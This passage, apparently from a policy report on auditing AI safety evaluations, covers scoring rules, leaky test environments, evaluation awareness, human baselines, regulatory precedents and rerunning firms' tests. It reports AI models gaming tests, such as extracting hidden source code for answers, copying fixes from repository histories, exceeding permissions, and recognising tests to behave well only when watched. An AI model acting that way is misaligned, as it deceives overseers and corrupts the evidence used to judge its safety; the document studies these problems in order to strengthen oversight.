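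Harnesses do not always make so much difference. When METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. METR (2026) reports that two models scored significantly higher with the old software, though the time horizons for all five stayed within the earlier margins of error. An auditor can run the same comparison to decide whether to examine the harness more closely.

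Scoring rules can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure and produced a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours. The margin of error for that estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours.

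METR did not treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends on the developer's own results and should not count as a separate measurement. An auditor should ask for the score under each plausible scoring rule, and treat the claim as unproven if the model passes under some rules and fails under others.

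The statistics can also be wrong. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. Until March 2026, its code included a penalty that made these curves too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models and tended to lower those of weak models. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR then ran a simple experiment that auditors could repeat. It changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the altered data produced a steeper curve. Since the horizon can fall when performance improves, it is risky to use alone as a safety threshold.

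### Test environments

In the Irregular incidents, a prompt told the models that they had no internet access when they did. Before a run, an auditor should check such settings from inside the test machine by trying to open an outside website, find the answer files and read anything left over from earlier runs. Zhu and colleagues cite a GPU programming benchmark that left correct answers in the GPU's memory, where agents could read them.

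Many test environments have left the answers where models could find them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the software projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Cursor, which makes coding software, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog. Closing off the histories and restricting internet access cut Claude's score from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score fell too. Part of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online manuals.

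An environment can also make a model look weaker than it is. In one benchmark of web tasks, limits on how often an agent could contact a site stopped agents from finishing. Pilot runs help find both problems. An agent that fails easy tasks may be blocked by the environment, and one that succeeds only at hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

Checks must continue during the run, because outside websites change and staff adjust settings. The tester can repeat the connection test before each batch and stop if traffic goes outside the permitted addresses. Somebody also has to review what the agents did. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether agents can improve scientific models. One agent does the work without access to the final test data, a second computes the score, and a third reads the record of every run for signs of cheating. The researchers checked the third agent's judgements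 against human ones. The same arrangement would suit a safety evaluation, provided the auditor also reads some of the records that the third agent passed.

### Evaluation awareness

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues measured this in 2025 by showing models records of both. Given one record of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved greatly since then. In June 2026, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not publish how often this occurred.

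A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when the results are reassuring. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of runs. Recognition also reduces the number of runs that count as evidence. If testers see no misbehaviour in 300 runs, the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate appears to be about 1%. But if the model recognised 270 of those runs as tests, only 30 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to about 10%.

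After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. In its launch results for Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may recognise the test more often. The zero alone does not help an overseer tell which, so the developer would also need to supply the number of runs and an estimate of how often the model suspected a test.

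To make that estimate, testers can read the model's written reasoning and compare its behaviour in runs where it mentions a test with its behaviour in the rest. They can also make the scenario more realistic and see whether misbehaviour increases. The first method fails if the model has learned to keep its suspicions out of its reasoning, so it matters that the developer has not trained the model on what that reasoning should look like. METR was mildly reassured that Sol's faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR said it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

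### Thresholds and human baselines

Thresholds often rest on human performance on the same test, which can be uncertain. METR's January 2026 tasks included 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. When METR later compared its estimates with measured times, 80% were within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%.

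The choice of human comparison can also decide whether a model appears to outperform people. In a competition on a small part of FrontierMath, the average team solved 19% of the problems and all the teams combined solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* estimates that the most informative human figure for the whole benchmark is between 30% and 50%. A firm could cite the combined score to justify a high danger threshold, or the average to advertise its model.

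ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3. It set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. The organisation says people can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48%. Both can be right if somebody solved each game but few people solved them all. The 48% estimate also suits OpenAI because it makes the company's model look better by comparison.

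An auditor should ask for the original records of who took part, how the researchers recruited them, what tools and time they had, and what happened to the results of those who failed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set the measures and criteria, because checking a firm's figure does not show that the firm chose the right measure.

### Whether auditing spoils a test

One objection to these audits is that they make tests less useful by exposing the questions. Each reviewer who sees a secret question might leak it, and developers can learn what a benchmark contains from a detailed list of its faults. Developers may also record the questions whenever they run the test on their own computers. This is a serious concern for a secret test of dangerous knowledge, but it hardly matters for a public benchmark, since the questions are already online.

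Private held-out sets solve much of the problem. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, and ARC-AGI-3's 135 games are divided into public, semi-private and fully private sets (ddxgz, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*). An auditor can review private questions on the benchmark author's premises and report what share are faulty without publishing the questions. OpenAI also recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unusual markers that help only if developers search for them when filtering training data.

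Some developers can see more of a private test than others. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so an overseer comparing OpenAI's score with a competitor's should use only the problems that OpenAI cannot see. Secrecy also means that fewer outsiders can spot mistakes, which may be one reason so many of FrontierMath's errors survived until 2026. Auditors should therefore have access to the questions, because excluding them would protect the test but leave its errors in place.

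Regularly retiring old questions and adding new ones, known as rotation, limits the damage from any leak. Rotation is expensive, and it can change a model's score even when the model has not changed. When METR enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised many of the old ones, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributed most of the movement to the new tasks and to chance. An overseer that rotates its questions should run several unchanged models on both the old and new sets before it applies an old threshold to new scores.

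## Approving a shared input once for all firms, and withdrawing approval

Checking a benchmark's questions, grader and software properly can take experts weeks. If five safety cases rely on the same benchmark, an overseer could review it once instead of five times. The overseer could approve a particular version for stated uses and leave each developer to show that its own test met the conditions. Insurance and nuclear regulators already do something like this. Regulators of pesticides and medicines have had to respond when a testing firm that many companies used turned out to be unreliable.

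### Hurricane models in Florida

Insurers use catastrophe models, which simulate large numbers of possible storms, to estimate how much they will pay in claims. Many insurers rely on the same few models. In 1995 Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a group of experts that decides which models are sound enough to support home insurance prices. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out its current procedure.

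The Commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year. They cover meteorology, statistics, damage to buildings, insurance calculations, software and general matters such as staff qualifications. The company that built a model files evidence against each standard. A "Professional Team" of outside specialists then visits the company, reads code and data, and supervises model runs so that the company cannot recalibrate the model just to produce the desired results. The team can react to a proposed correction but may not tell the company how to fix a fault, which makes the reviewers less likely to judge their own advice.

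The Commission discusses trade secrets in a closed meeting and votes in public. To be accepted, a model must win a majority vote on every standard. The acceptance letter specifies the version, computing platform and settings that insurers may use. Insurers may not modify the model in a rate filing. Acceptance under the 2025 standards expires on 1 November 2029, and insurers may use a model for up to 120 days after its acceptance expires.

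If the company discovers that the model its clients use differs from the accepted one, it must tell the Commission without delay. The consequences depend on how much the results change.

| Change in results | Consequence |
|---|---|
| None | The company documents the difference and the acceptance stands |
| Expected losses in some postcode areas change by up to 1%, or the largest probable losses change very slightly | The Commission reviews a corrected model, and suspends acceptance if the company misses the deadline |
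| Anything larger | Immediate suspension, then withdrawal if the company has not corrected the model within 60 days |

A company with both a hurricane model and a flood model must also report an error in one model if the other is likely to have the same error.

The procedure is thorough, but it examines each model separately. It requires every hurricane model to use land-cover data consistent with the same national database. Forests slow the wind more than open ground does, so if the database listed a forest as open ground, every accepted model could misjudge the damage nearby. A reviewer who checked that a model used the required data would not find the error. The Commission defines "accurate" as meeting its standards, and accepts that this cannot mean matching the facts exactly.

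In November 2025, five of the Commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The Professional Team still had specialists in all three fields, but fewer voting members had the expertise to question the team's findings.

### Topical reports in nuclear licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves a method or design once when several nuclear plants want to adopt it. The sponsor, a reactor vendor or a group of plant owners, describes it in a "topical report", and NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2022) explains how staff review the report. Staff draft a safety evaluation with "holes" where information is missing, and send the sponsor questions to get that information. Confirming a minor revision nominally takes three months, while a complex new report can take two years. The sponsor normally pays the full cost of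 the review.

The final evaluation sets limitations on where the method applies and conditions on what else a plant must supply. For example, a calculation might be acceptable only within a certain range of pressures, and a plant might have to provide an analysis of its own equipment. The sponsor then publishes an approved version, with "-A" added to the title. This version includes the NRC's evaluation and either the staff's questions and the answers or a table showing where the answers changed the text. Plants may cite it only after staff check that its technical content hasn't changed since the review.

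In each later application, the plant relies on the NRC's approval of the method but has to address every condition itself. An approved AI benchmark could work the same way. The approval might cover only English-language questions and carry the condition that each developer has people re-mark a sample of its own model's answers.

The scope of an approval is negotiated. NRC/NEI's *Topical Report Process* (2009), slides for a meeting between the regulator and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, included proposed guidance that reviewers should approve as wide a scope as the report justified. The 2022 instructions are likewise meant to avoid unnecessary restrictions. Wide approval is sensible up to a point, because each extra condition gives every plant more to prove, but without conditions a plant could use a method in circumstances that nobody had examined.

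The instructions set no expiry date for an approved report. An AI benchmark would need one, though a calculation about steel or water may not. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it, so even the term of a Florida acceptance, a little over two years under the 2025 standards, would be too long.

### What each user must still check

Financial auditors have detailed rules for relying on somebody else's review. Suppose one payroll company pays the staff of 300 businesses. It hires one auditor to examine its controls and write a report for the businesses' auditors, instead of admitting each of them. American auditors call this a SOC 1 report, and the international standard is ISAE 3402. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, and lists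 the tests and their results.

Each client's auditor may use a Type 2 report as evidence about the payroll company but must decide whether it is good enough. The auditor checks that the report's author was competent and independent, that the report covers the right services and dates, and that its tests are relevant to the client's accounts. Some reports leave out the payroll company's own suppliers, so the auditor may need separate evidence about them. The client's auditor remains responsible for the opinion on the accounts.

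The report also lists controls that the payroll company expects its clients to operate. For example, the company may pay everyone on a client's list correctly but rely on the client to remove people who have left. If the client forgets, former employees still get paid, even though the payroll company made no mistake. In the Irregular incidents, a comparable rule would have required each developer to test for an internet connection before its models started work, whatever Irregular had said about the environment.

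European insurance law puts more of the burden on the user. Under the Solvency II directive, an insurer may calculate its required capital with an internal model if its supervisor approves. Under Article 126, an insurer that buys a model or data from somebody else must still meet the usual requirements. The insurer must validate the results, document the model's limits and understand the model well enough to use it in its own decisions. Under the EU insurance authority's guidelines, insurers should also avoid relying too heavily on one provider.

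Each insurer needs its own approval, so supervisors may examine the same bought-in model many times. That costs more than Florida's system, and an insurer may learn little about a model whose supplier keeps the details secret. But an insurer that has to validate a model against its own claims data may notice that the model fits its buildings badly, which a general review could miss.

Florida's ban on modification is meant to stop insurers from adjusting a model to get the price they want, and Solvency II's duty to validate is meant to stop them from accepting a bad model because somebody else approved it. AI developers could do either with a benchmark. A developer that finds a fault in an approved test should have to report it and show its score with and without the correction, but it should not be allowed to correct the test privately.

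### When a testing laboratory fails

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) tested chemicals on animals for the companies that made them. Rosner and Markowitz, in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*, report that IBT ran about 22,000 toxicology studies for scores of corporations and did 35% to 40% of all tests in private American laboratories. In 1976 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found discrepancies between IBT's raw data and its reports. Monsanto, an IBT customer, says in *Testing fraud* (2005) that the FDA found them during a routine inspection. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then ordered an audit of the IBT studies that supported pesticide approvals.

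Accounts differ on how many studies failed. Histories of laboratory regulation often report that 618 of 867 audited studies, or 71%, were invalid. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an advocacy article based on a meeting transcript, reports that EPA accepted a figure of more than 80%. At the same meeting, an EPA official argued that IBT had performed many studies satisfactorily and that replacing all of them was in nobody's interest. The two percentages may refer to different groups of studies, and neither is a reliable estimate for all 22,000.

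In July 1980, four years after the discovery, EPA set out how it would deal with the gaps. Manufacturers had to replace missing data. Minor gaps went through the normal registration process, but EPA would consider cancelling a product if all the data behind it were invalid. If an audit revealed unreported harmful effects, the manufacturer had to replace the study.

In 1981, Hoffman reported in *Four indicted for falsifying safety data* that EPA had asked one manufacturer to repeat false studies of two pesticide ingredients, and that IBT had studied another 200 ingredients in the early 1970s. Monsanto says it repeated the studies of its herbicide Roundup. Rosner and Markowitz report that employees of both IBT and Monsanto were convicted as a result of the scandal, so an overseer shouldn't assume that every customer of a dishonest laboratory is a victim.

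After the IBT allegations, EPA proposed standards for laboratory work, which it issued in November 1983 as "Good Lab Practices" (EPA 1983). Inspectors check, among other things, that a laboratory's final report accurately reflects its raw data. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that EPA inspected only 51 to 80 of about 1,400 laboratories a year from 2009 to 2013, while cutting the programme's budget and staff by about half (GAO 2014). If EPA had picked laboratories at random, one that falsified data for five years would have had a 17% to 25% chance of being inspected in that time. EPA tries to choose laboratories by priority, which should improve those odds, but GAO found that the database EPA used for this was incomplete.

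Laboratories also get notice of inspections. *EPA Good Laboratory Practice Program Regulatory Update* (Armstead, 2026) advises them to tell the sponsors of the studies under audit, gather the raw data and hold a rehearsal. Notice makes an inspection more efficient but also gives a dishonest laboratory time to prepare.

Medicine regulators have faced the same problem with contract research organisations, which run trials for drug companies. Many of these trials test whether a generic medicine releases the same amount of active substance in the body as the original. The table compares two reviews by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), using its *GVK Biosciences* (2015), *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023) and *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024), which is its final account of the Synapse case.

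| | GVK Biosciences, Hyderabad | Synapse Labs, Pune |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the problem | French medicines agency | Spanish medicines agency |
| What it found | Staff had manipulated heart recordings over at least five years | Irregular study data, poor documentation and inadequate computer systems |
| EU review began | September 2014 | July 2023 |
| Binding decision | 16 July 2015 | 24 May 2024 |
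| Products affected | About 1,000 forms and strengths | Over 400 medicines |
| Kept because other data supported them | About 300 | About 35, and one more after a re-examination |
| Medicines without good alternatives | Companies had 12 months to submit more data | Countries could delay suspension for up to two years, with new data due within one |

EMA recommended suspending the rest because the companies could no longer show that these medicines were equivalent to the originals. It found no evidence in either case that the medicines had harmed anyone or failed to work. AI safety claims should be held to the same test. If a benchmark is found to be unreliable, a claim that depends on it becomes unproven, even if the model turns out to be safe.

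Roughly 30% of products survived in the GVK case, compared with about 9% in the Synapse case. The two figures measure slightly different things, but in both cases a company with good evidence from elsewhere could keep its product on the market.

Inspectors exposed the problems at IBT, GVK and Synapse by visiting the laboratories, where they could compare reports with original records, which readers of the customers' applications could not do. One agency can also use another's findings. According to CenterWatch's *EMA suspends Semler’s medicines over flawed studies*, EMA rejected studies by the research firm Semler after inspections by the FDA and the World Health Organization.

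### A procedure for AI tests and testing firms

An AI overseer could combine Florida's inspections and expiry dates with the NRC's conditions. The time limits below are proposals and would need adjusting in practice.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The supplier names one version and the safety claims that it should support | Before any safety case relies on the approval |
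| Evidence | The supplier provides the questions, code, grading records, known faults and a list of its own suppliers, and the overseer checks them | Three months |
| Conditions | The overseer states which models, settings and claims the approval covers, and what each developer must check | Published with the decision |
| Version control | The supplier reports every change, and the overseer decides whether it needs a new review | Before the new version comes into use |
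| Expiry | The supplier applies again, with evidence from the year's use | One year, or earlier if models approach the maximum score |
| Defect report | A supplier, developer or auditor reports a suspected fault | Two working days |
| Notice | The overseer warns every developer whose safety case uses the input | One working day |
| Reopening | Developers reassess the affected claims in an order set by the overseer | Depends on the risk |

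Academics who release a free benchmark may not want to apply for its approval. The developers that want to use it could then apply together and pay for the review, as nuclear plant owners do with topical reports. The overseer would still need the academics to explain how the questions were written. If they declined, the overseer could limit the approval or refuse it.

For the biology benchmark in the earlier example, the approval might cover version 2.1 for claims about what a novice could do with a text-only model. Each developer would have to use the approved web-search settings, report how many attempts the model had at each problem, and have biologists re-mark 50 of the model's answers. The re-marking would catch a grader that worked well on the models used in the review but badly on a new one. The approval would also state that a good score is not evidence about image-based advice, which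 the benchmark doesn't test.

A testing firm is harder to approve than a set of questions because its staff and networks keep changing. An approval modelled on a Type 2 report would cover named environments over a stated period, and the developer would have to show that its own tests ran in those environments during that period. If the review ended in September and the test took place in November, somebody would have to check what had changed in between.

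A company can change the model behind an online AI grader without changing the grader's name, so the supplier should keep the approved version available unchanged. Each developer could also run the grader on 200 answers with known verdicts before every evaluation, and stop if the results differed from those recorded in the approval.

Suppliers should report a suspected fault without waiting to prove it. The NRC's Part 21 rules on defects are a useful precedent. Under them, a supplier that cannot evaluate a possible defect in a safety-related component must tell the affected buyers within five working days so that they can evaluate it. Benchmark authors will often be unable to evaluate a fault themselves, because they don't know how each developer uses the score.

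For the same reason, Florida's percentage limits would not work well for AI. A change of one percentage point hardly matters to a developer whose model scored 20% against a danger threshold of 50%, but it could reverse the conclusion for one that reported 49.5%. The overseer, not the supplier, should therefore use the register of claims to judge how serious a fault is. It should also treat prompt reports more leniently than concealment, since a supplier that expects to lose its approval at once has a strong reason to conceal a fault.

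### Which safety cases to reopen first

Suppose the overseer learns that an approved grader rejects too many correct answers. Nine claims use the grader, and six of them have no other adequate support, as in the earlier register. Based on a sample, the grader rejects an estimated 12% to 32% of correct answers. A score of 50% would count as dangerous.

A quick calculation separates the urgent claims from the others. Even if the grader rejected 32% of correct answers, a reported score below 34% would mean a real score below 50%, because 34 ÷ 0.68 is 50. Chance in the choice of questions adds some uncertainty, so a claim just below 34% still needs care. A reported 45%, on the other hand, would mean a real score above 50% even at the lowest estimate of the error. The overseer could then work in this order:

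| Claims | Number | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No other support, and the model is awaiting release | 1 | No release on the strength of this claim until the developer has corrected the score |
| No other support, model in use, score could really be above the threshold | 3 | Extra safeguards at once, with a corrected score within two weeks |
| No other support, model in use, score well below 34% | 2 | Corrected score within two months |
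| Other support | 3 | Confirm that the other evidence doesn't use the grader, then correct the score at the next revision |

Within each group, claims about the worst harms come first. The unreleased model is first on the list because delaying a release usually disrupts fewer people than withdrawing a service they already use. EMA similarly refused new approvals that relied solely on Synapse's data but let countries postpone suspending critical medicines.

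AI developers could abuse that exception, since every developer could argue that its customers depend on its model. EMA let national authorities decide which medicines were critical, and an AI overseer should likewise not let developers decide which models are critical. A model that stayed in use would need temporary safeguards suited to the claim in doubt, such as blocking detailed laboratory advice until the new score arrived.

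AI developers should be able to correct the evidence much faster than pesticide makers could. A long-term animal study can take two years, but a developer that kept its model's answers can have people or a sound grader re-mark them in days. If the fault is in the questions or the test environment, the developer has to run the test again. If it has deleted the answers or can no longer run the old model, it must find other support for the claim.

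The overseer should also look for the fault in related products, as Florida requires for flood models. A company may have used the faulty grader to select questions for another benchmark, or used its verdicts to train a newer grader. Those inputs would need review even if nobody had reported a problem with them.

### Whether approval entrenches one test

Once an overseer has approved a benchmark, a developer has little reason to pay for a different one. Researchers may stop building alternatives, and developers may train their models to do well on the approved questions. If reviewers miss an error in the benchmark, it affects every safety case that uses the benchmark, and the official endorsement makes users less likely to look for it.

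Suppose each test has a 10% chance of a serious fault. If five developers use five unrelated tests, there is a 41% chance that at least one safety case is wrong, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five are. If they share one test, there is a 10% chance that all five are wrong. The average number of wrong cases is 0.5 either way. A central review that cut the chance of a fault to 2% would lower the average to 0.1, but if the shared test did fail, no developer would have a sound result that might expose the error.

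Developers would keep sharing tests even if regulators refused to approve them. Four developers used Irregular in 2026 without any regulator's approval. The case for approval is strongest where developers already rely on the same input and nobody has examined it independently.

Approving several tests for the same danger would reduce the risk of entrenchment. After about twelve years of work, Florida had reviewed eight models, five of which met its standards at the time. But a choice of tests lets a developer pick the one on which its model looks safest. To prevent this, each developer could name its tests before running them and report the results of every approved test it ran. The overseer would also have to compare the approved tests, since two benchmarks with the same source material would offer less choice than they appeared to.

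A developer should also remain free to use an unapproved test if it supplies all the evidence itself. Developers could then show that new tests work in practice before anyone applied for approval. For some dangers, though, only one good test may exist, and building a second could take years. The overseer could still approve that test, on the condition that no claim about catastrophic harm depends on it alone.

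## Auditing the outputs: rerunning evaluations and testing the argument

After auditing the shared inputs, an auditor still has to check how each firm used them and whether the results support its claims. Outside reviewers tried parts of this on Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 and 2026 and spent more effort examining the company's arguments than repeating its tests.

### Confirming which model the firm tested

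The auditor first confirms that the tested model is the one in use. An auditor with access to the firm's servers can do this by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. If the tested file and the file on the production servers have the same hash, they are the same model. Without that access, the auditor can send the same several hundred prompts to both models and compare how often each model gives each answer. Brundage and colleagues propose statistical signatures of this kind for checking deployed models.

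Identical files can still behave differently if the firm changes the standing instructions, the filters or the tools around them. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a well-controlled product while a riskier version runs elsewhere in the company. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where bioweapon filters were off for contractor chats. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed the lapse in its August 2026 Risk Report. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the gap lasted eleven months. An auditor who tested the filters only on the public product might well have found them working.

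Comparing the tested model with the deployed one is harder in tests of dangerous abilities, because developers often remove the model's safeguards first. The auditor should ask how the developer modified the model and check that it still performs as well on ordinary tasks. A clumsy modification could make the model less capable and the result falsely reassuring.

Firms also apply conclusions about one model to the next. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that its alignment was unlikely to be dramatically different. METR disagreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), partly because of unpublished information about training. It thought the changes might be large enough that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one.

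### Drawing a sample and rerunning it

The auditor should rerun every evaluation that is the only support for a claim, then draw a random sample from the rest. If 60 others remain and the firm misreported six of them, a sample of 20 has a 92% chance of including at least one of the six. The auditor draws the sample after the firm has filed its case, so that the firm cannot prepare the chosen evaluations more carefully than the others.

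Finding one error gives an auditor reason to check a larger sample of the developer's results. Anthropic told METR privately that its own tests of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

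Now take one sampled evaluation, a simulated cyberattack. The firm reports 12 successes in 100 attempts, or 12%. The auditor runs the same exercise 50 times and gets 14 successes, or 28%. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor assumes that both groups of attempts have the same true success rate. The best estimate of that rate is 26 successes in 150 attempts, or 17.3%. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score:

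z = (0.28 − 0.12) ÷ √(0.173 × 0.827 × (1/100 + 1/50)) ≈ 2.4

If the true rates were equal, the probability (p) of a gap at least this large in either direction would be about 0.015. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives about 0.02. The rerun is therefore good evidence that the rates differ, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 30 percentage points.

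The gap could still be due to chance, especially if this was one of many reruns. An auditor who reruns 20 accurately reported evaluations has about a 26% chance of finding at least one gap this unlikely. It is better to decide in advance which results will trigger a second rerun. Here the auditor could make 200 new attempts and expect about 24 successes if the firm's figure is right, or about 56 if the auditor's is.

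If the gap persists, the two parties may have elicited the model's capabilities differently. The auditor can rerun the exercise with the firm's prompts, tools and time limits, then change them one at a time. If the success rate falls to 12% under the firm's settings, the difference in settings explains the gap.

The firm may also have reported its results selectively. A model with a true success rate of 20% has about a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding 12 times or fewer in one batch of 100 attempts. If the firm runs five batches and reports the lowest, the chance rises to about 1 in 8. This can happen without falsification, because staff may sincerely believe that the earlier batches were trial runs. The auditor should ask for a list of every run, including abandoned ones, and compare it with records of the computing time used.

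The auditor should use the higher of the two results, as with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, provided that the successes behind it are genuine. If the auditor averaged the results and 20% counted as dangerous, the combined figure of 17% would clear the model even though it did much better in the auditor's test.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what the model wrote, which tools it used and what happened. The transcripts might show that 30 of the firm's 88 failed attempts ran out of time. Excluding those would raise the firm's success rate to 12 in 70, or 17%, and the gap between the two results would no longer be statistically significant (p is about 0.16). But the unfinished attempts may have been the hardest ones, so the auditor should repeat them with more time before excluding them. The auditor should also separate refusals and tool crashes from real failures, because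 neither shows that the model lacks the ability.

Few auditors can read every transcript, so an AI model usually searches them and people check its work, including some transcripts it did not flag. In a hypothetical example, the search flags 400 of 10,000 transcripts, and people find a real problem in 200 of them. They also read a random sample of 300 from the other 9,600 and find problems in three. That is 1%, so the search probably missed about 96 problems and found roughly two-thirds of the total. But because this estimate is based on only three cases, the number missed could be anywhere between about 20 and 280.

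The auditor also has to check which records the search covered. Anthropic ran an automated scan of training tasks to find any that might reward power-seeking, but the scan failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had people look over those tasks, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

A model that reads the results may share blind spots with the tested model if both come from the same family. Anthropic, for example, relied largely on the older Opus 4.5 to grade the results in some of its tests of Opus 4.6. In such cases, the auditor should have people read a larger sample.

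### Testing whether the model did its best

Developers sometimes omit basic techniques when they evaluate their models. In an October 2024 entry in its public record of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations lacked chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, or best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities to be low.

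Best-of-N scoring can change a result greatly. A model that succeeds in 12% of attempts would succeed at least once in ten attempts 72% of the time if the attempts were independent. They rarely are, because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly. The auditor should also ask whether an attacker could recognise the successful attempt. Someone trying to break into a computer would know at once which attempt had worked, but a novice with ten laboratory procedures might not.

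In a budget check, the auditor repeats the test with two, five and ten times the computing budget to see whether the score keeps rising. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on designing RNA sequences, for instance, it gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the fragments of text in which models read and write. That many tokens cost about $50 at the price of its sister model, Fable 5.1, while the two to three hours allowed to human participants would cost several hundred dollars in specialists' wages. A larger budget might have made no difference to the model's score, but the auditor would have to rerun the test with one to find out.

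Past some point, more elicitation is unrealistic. In 2025 METR thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4 could reliably do hour-long software tasks if its answer were chosen by a vote over 1,000 attempts. METR did not consider this strong evidence of danger, because the method would be expensive and impractical, and the model would probably still be far less capable than sabotage requires.

### Tracing each claim to its evidence

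METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how much an auditor can learn without running a test. It covers one chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 report, which claimed a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to measure further progress, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR traced the claim back to the survey form.

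The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 0.1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 40%. METR concluded that the answers could not support a claim of very low risk.

Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic questioned those five again and found that they had misread the question or had become less optimistic about the model. One of them never directly answered the question about the threshold. Following up only with people who gave alarming answers can bias a survey, though METR had seen summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong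 pressure.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence insufficient to show it. It relied instead on its own tests and on several months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR also published a second version of its review that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but it recommends the original, which assesses the report as Anthropic issued it (METR, 2026).

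The auditor also has to check whether the threshold has changed. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The company revised it in May 2026, and according to The Next Web it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic accepted that its models might give such people significant help but said that they did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to match the threshold more closely to the danger it had in mind. That may be right, but an auditor should report the result under both definitions, because a reader who saw only "below the threshold" would not know that the threshold had changed.

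### Searching for defeaters

The auditor next lists the defeaters for each claim (the reasons it might be false) and asks what evidence would rebut them. The first three examples below come from METR's reviews of Anthropic, and the fourth concerns the biological example from earlier sections.

| Claim | Reason to doubt it | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Concealing a motive may be a simple task that needs no written reasoning | Attempts to train a model to evade its monitors |
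| Tests of Opus 4.6 found no dangerous goals | The model may have recognised that the scenarios were artificial | A study of how far this recognition changes its behaviour |
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research, so the risk is low | Automating most of the work could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction | Measurements of how fast AI research is progressing |
| A low laboratory score means that novices would get no serious help | Written instructions may be enough | A trial with real novices |

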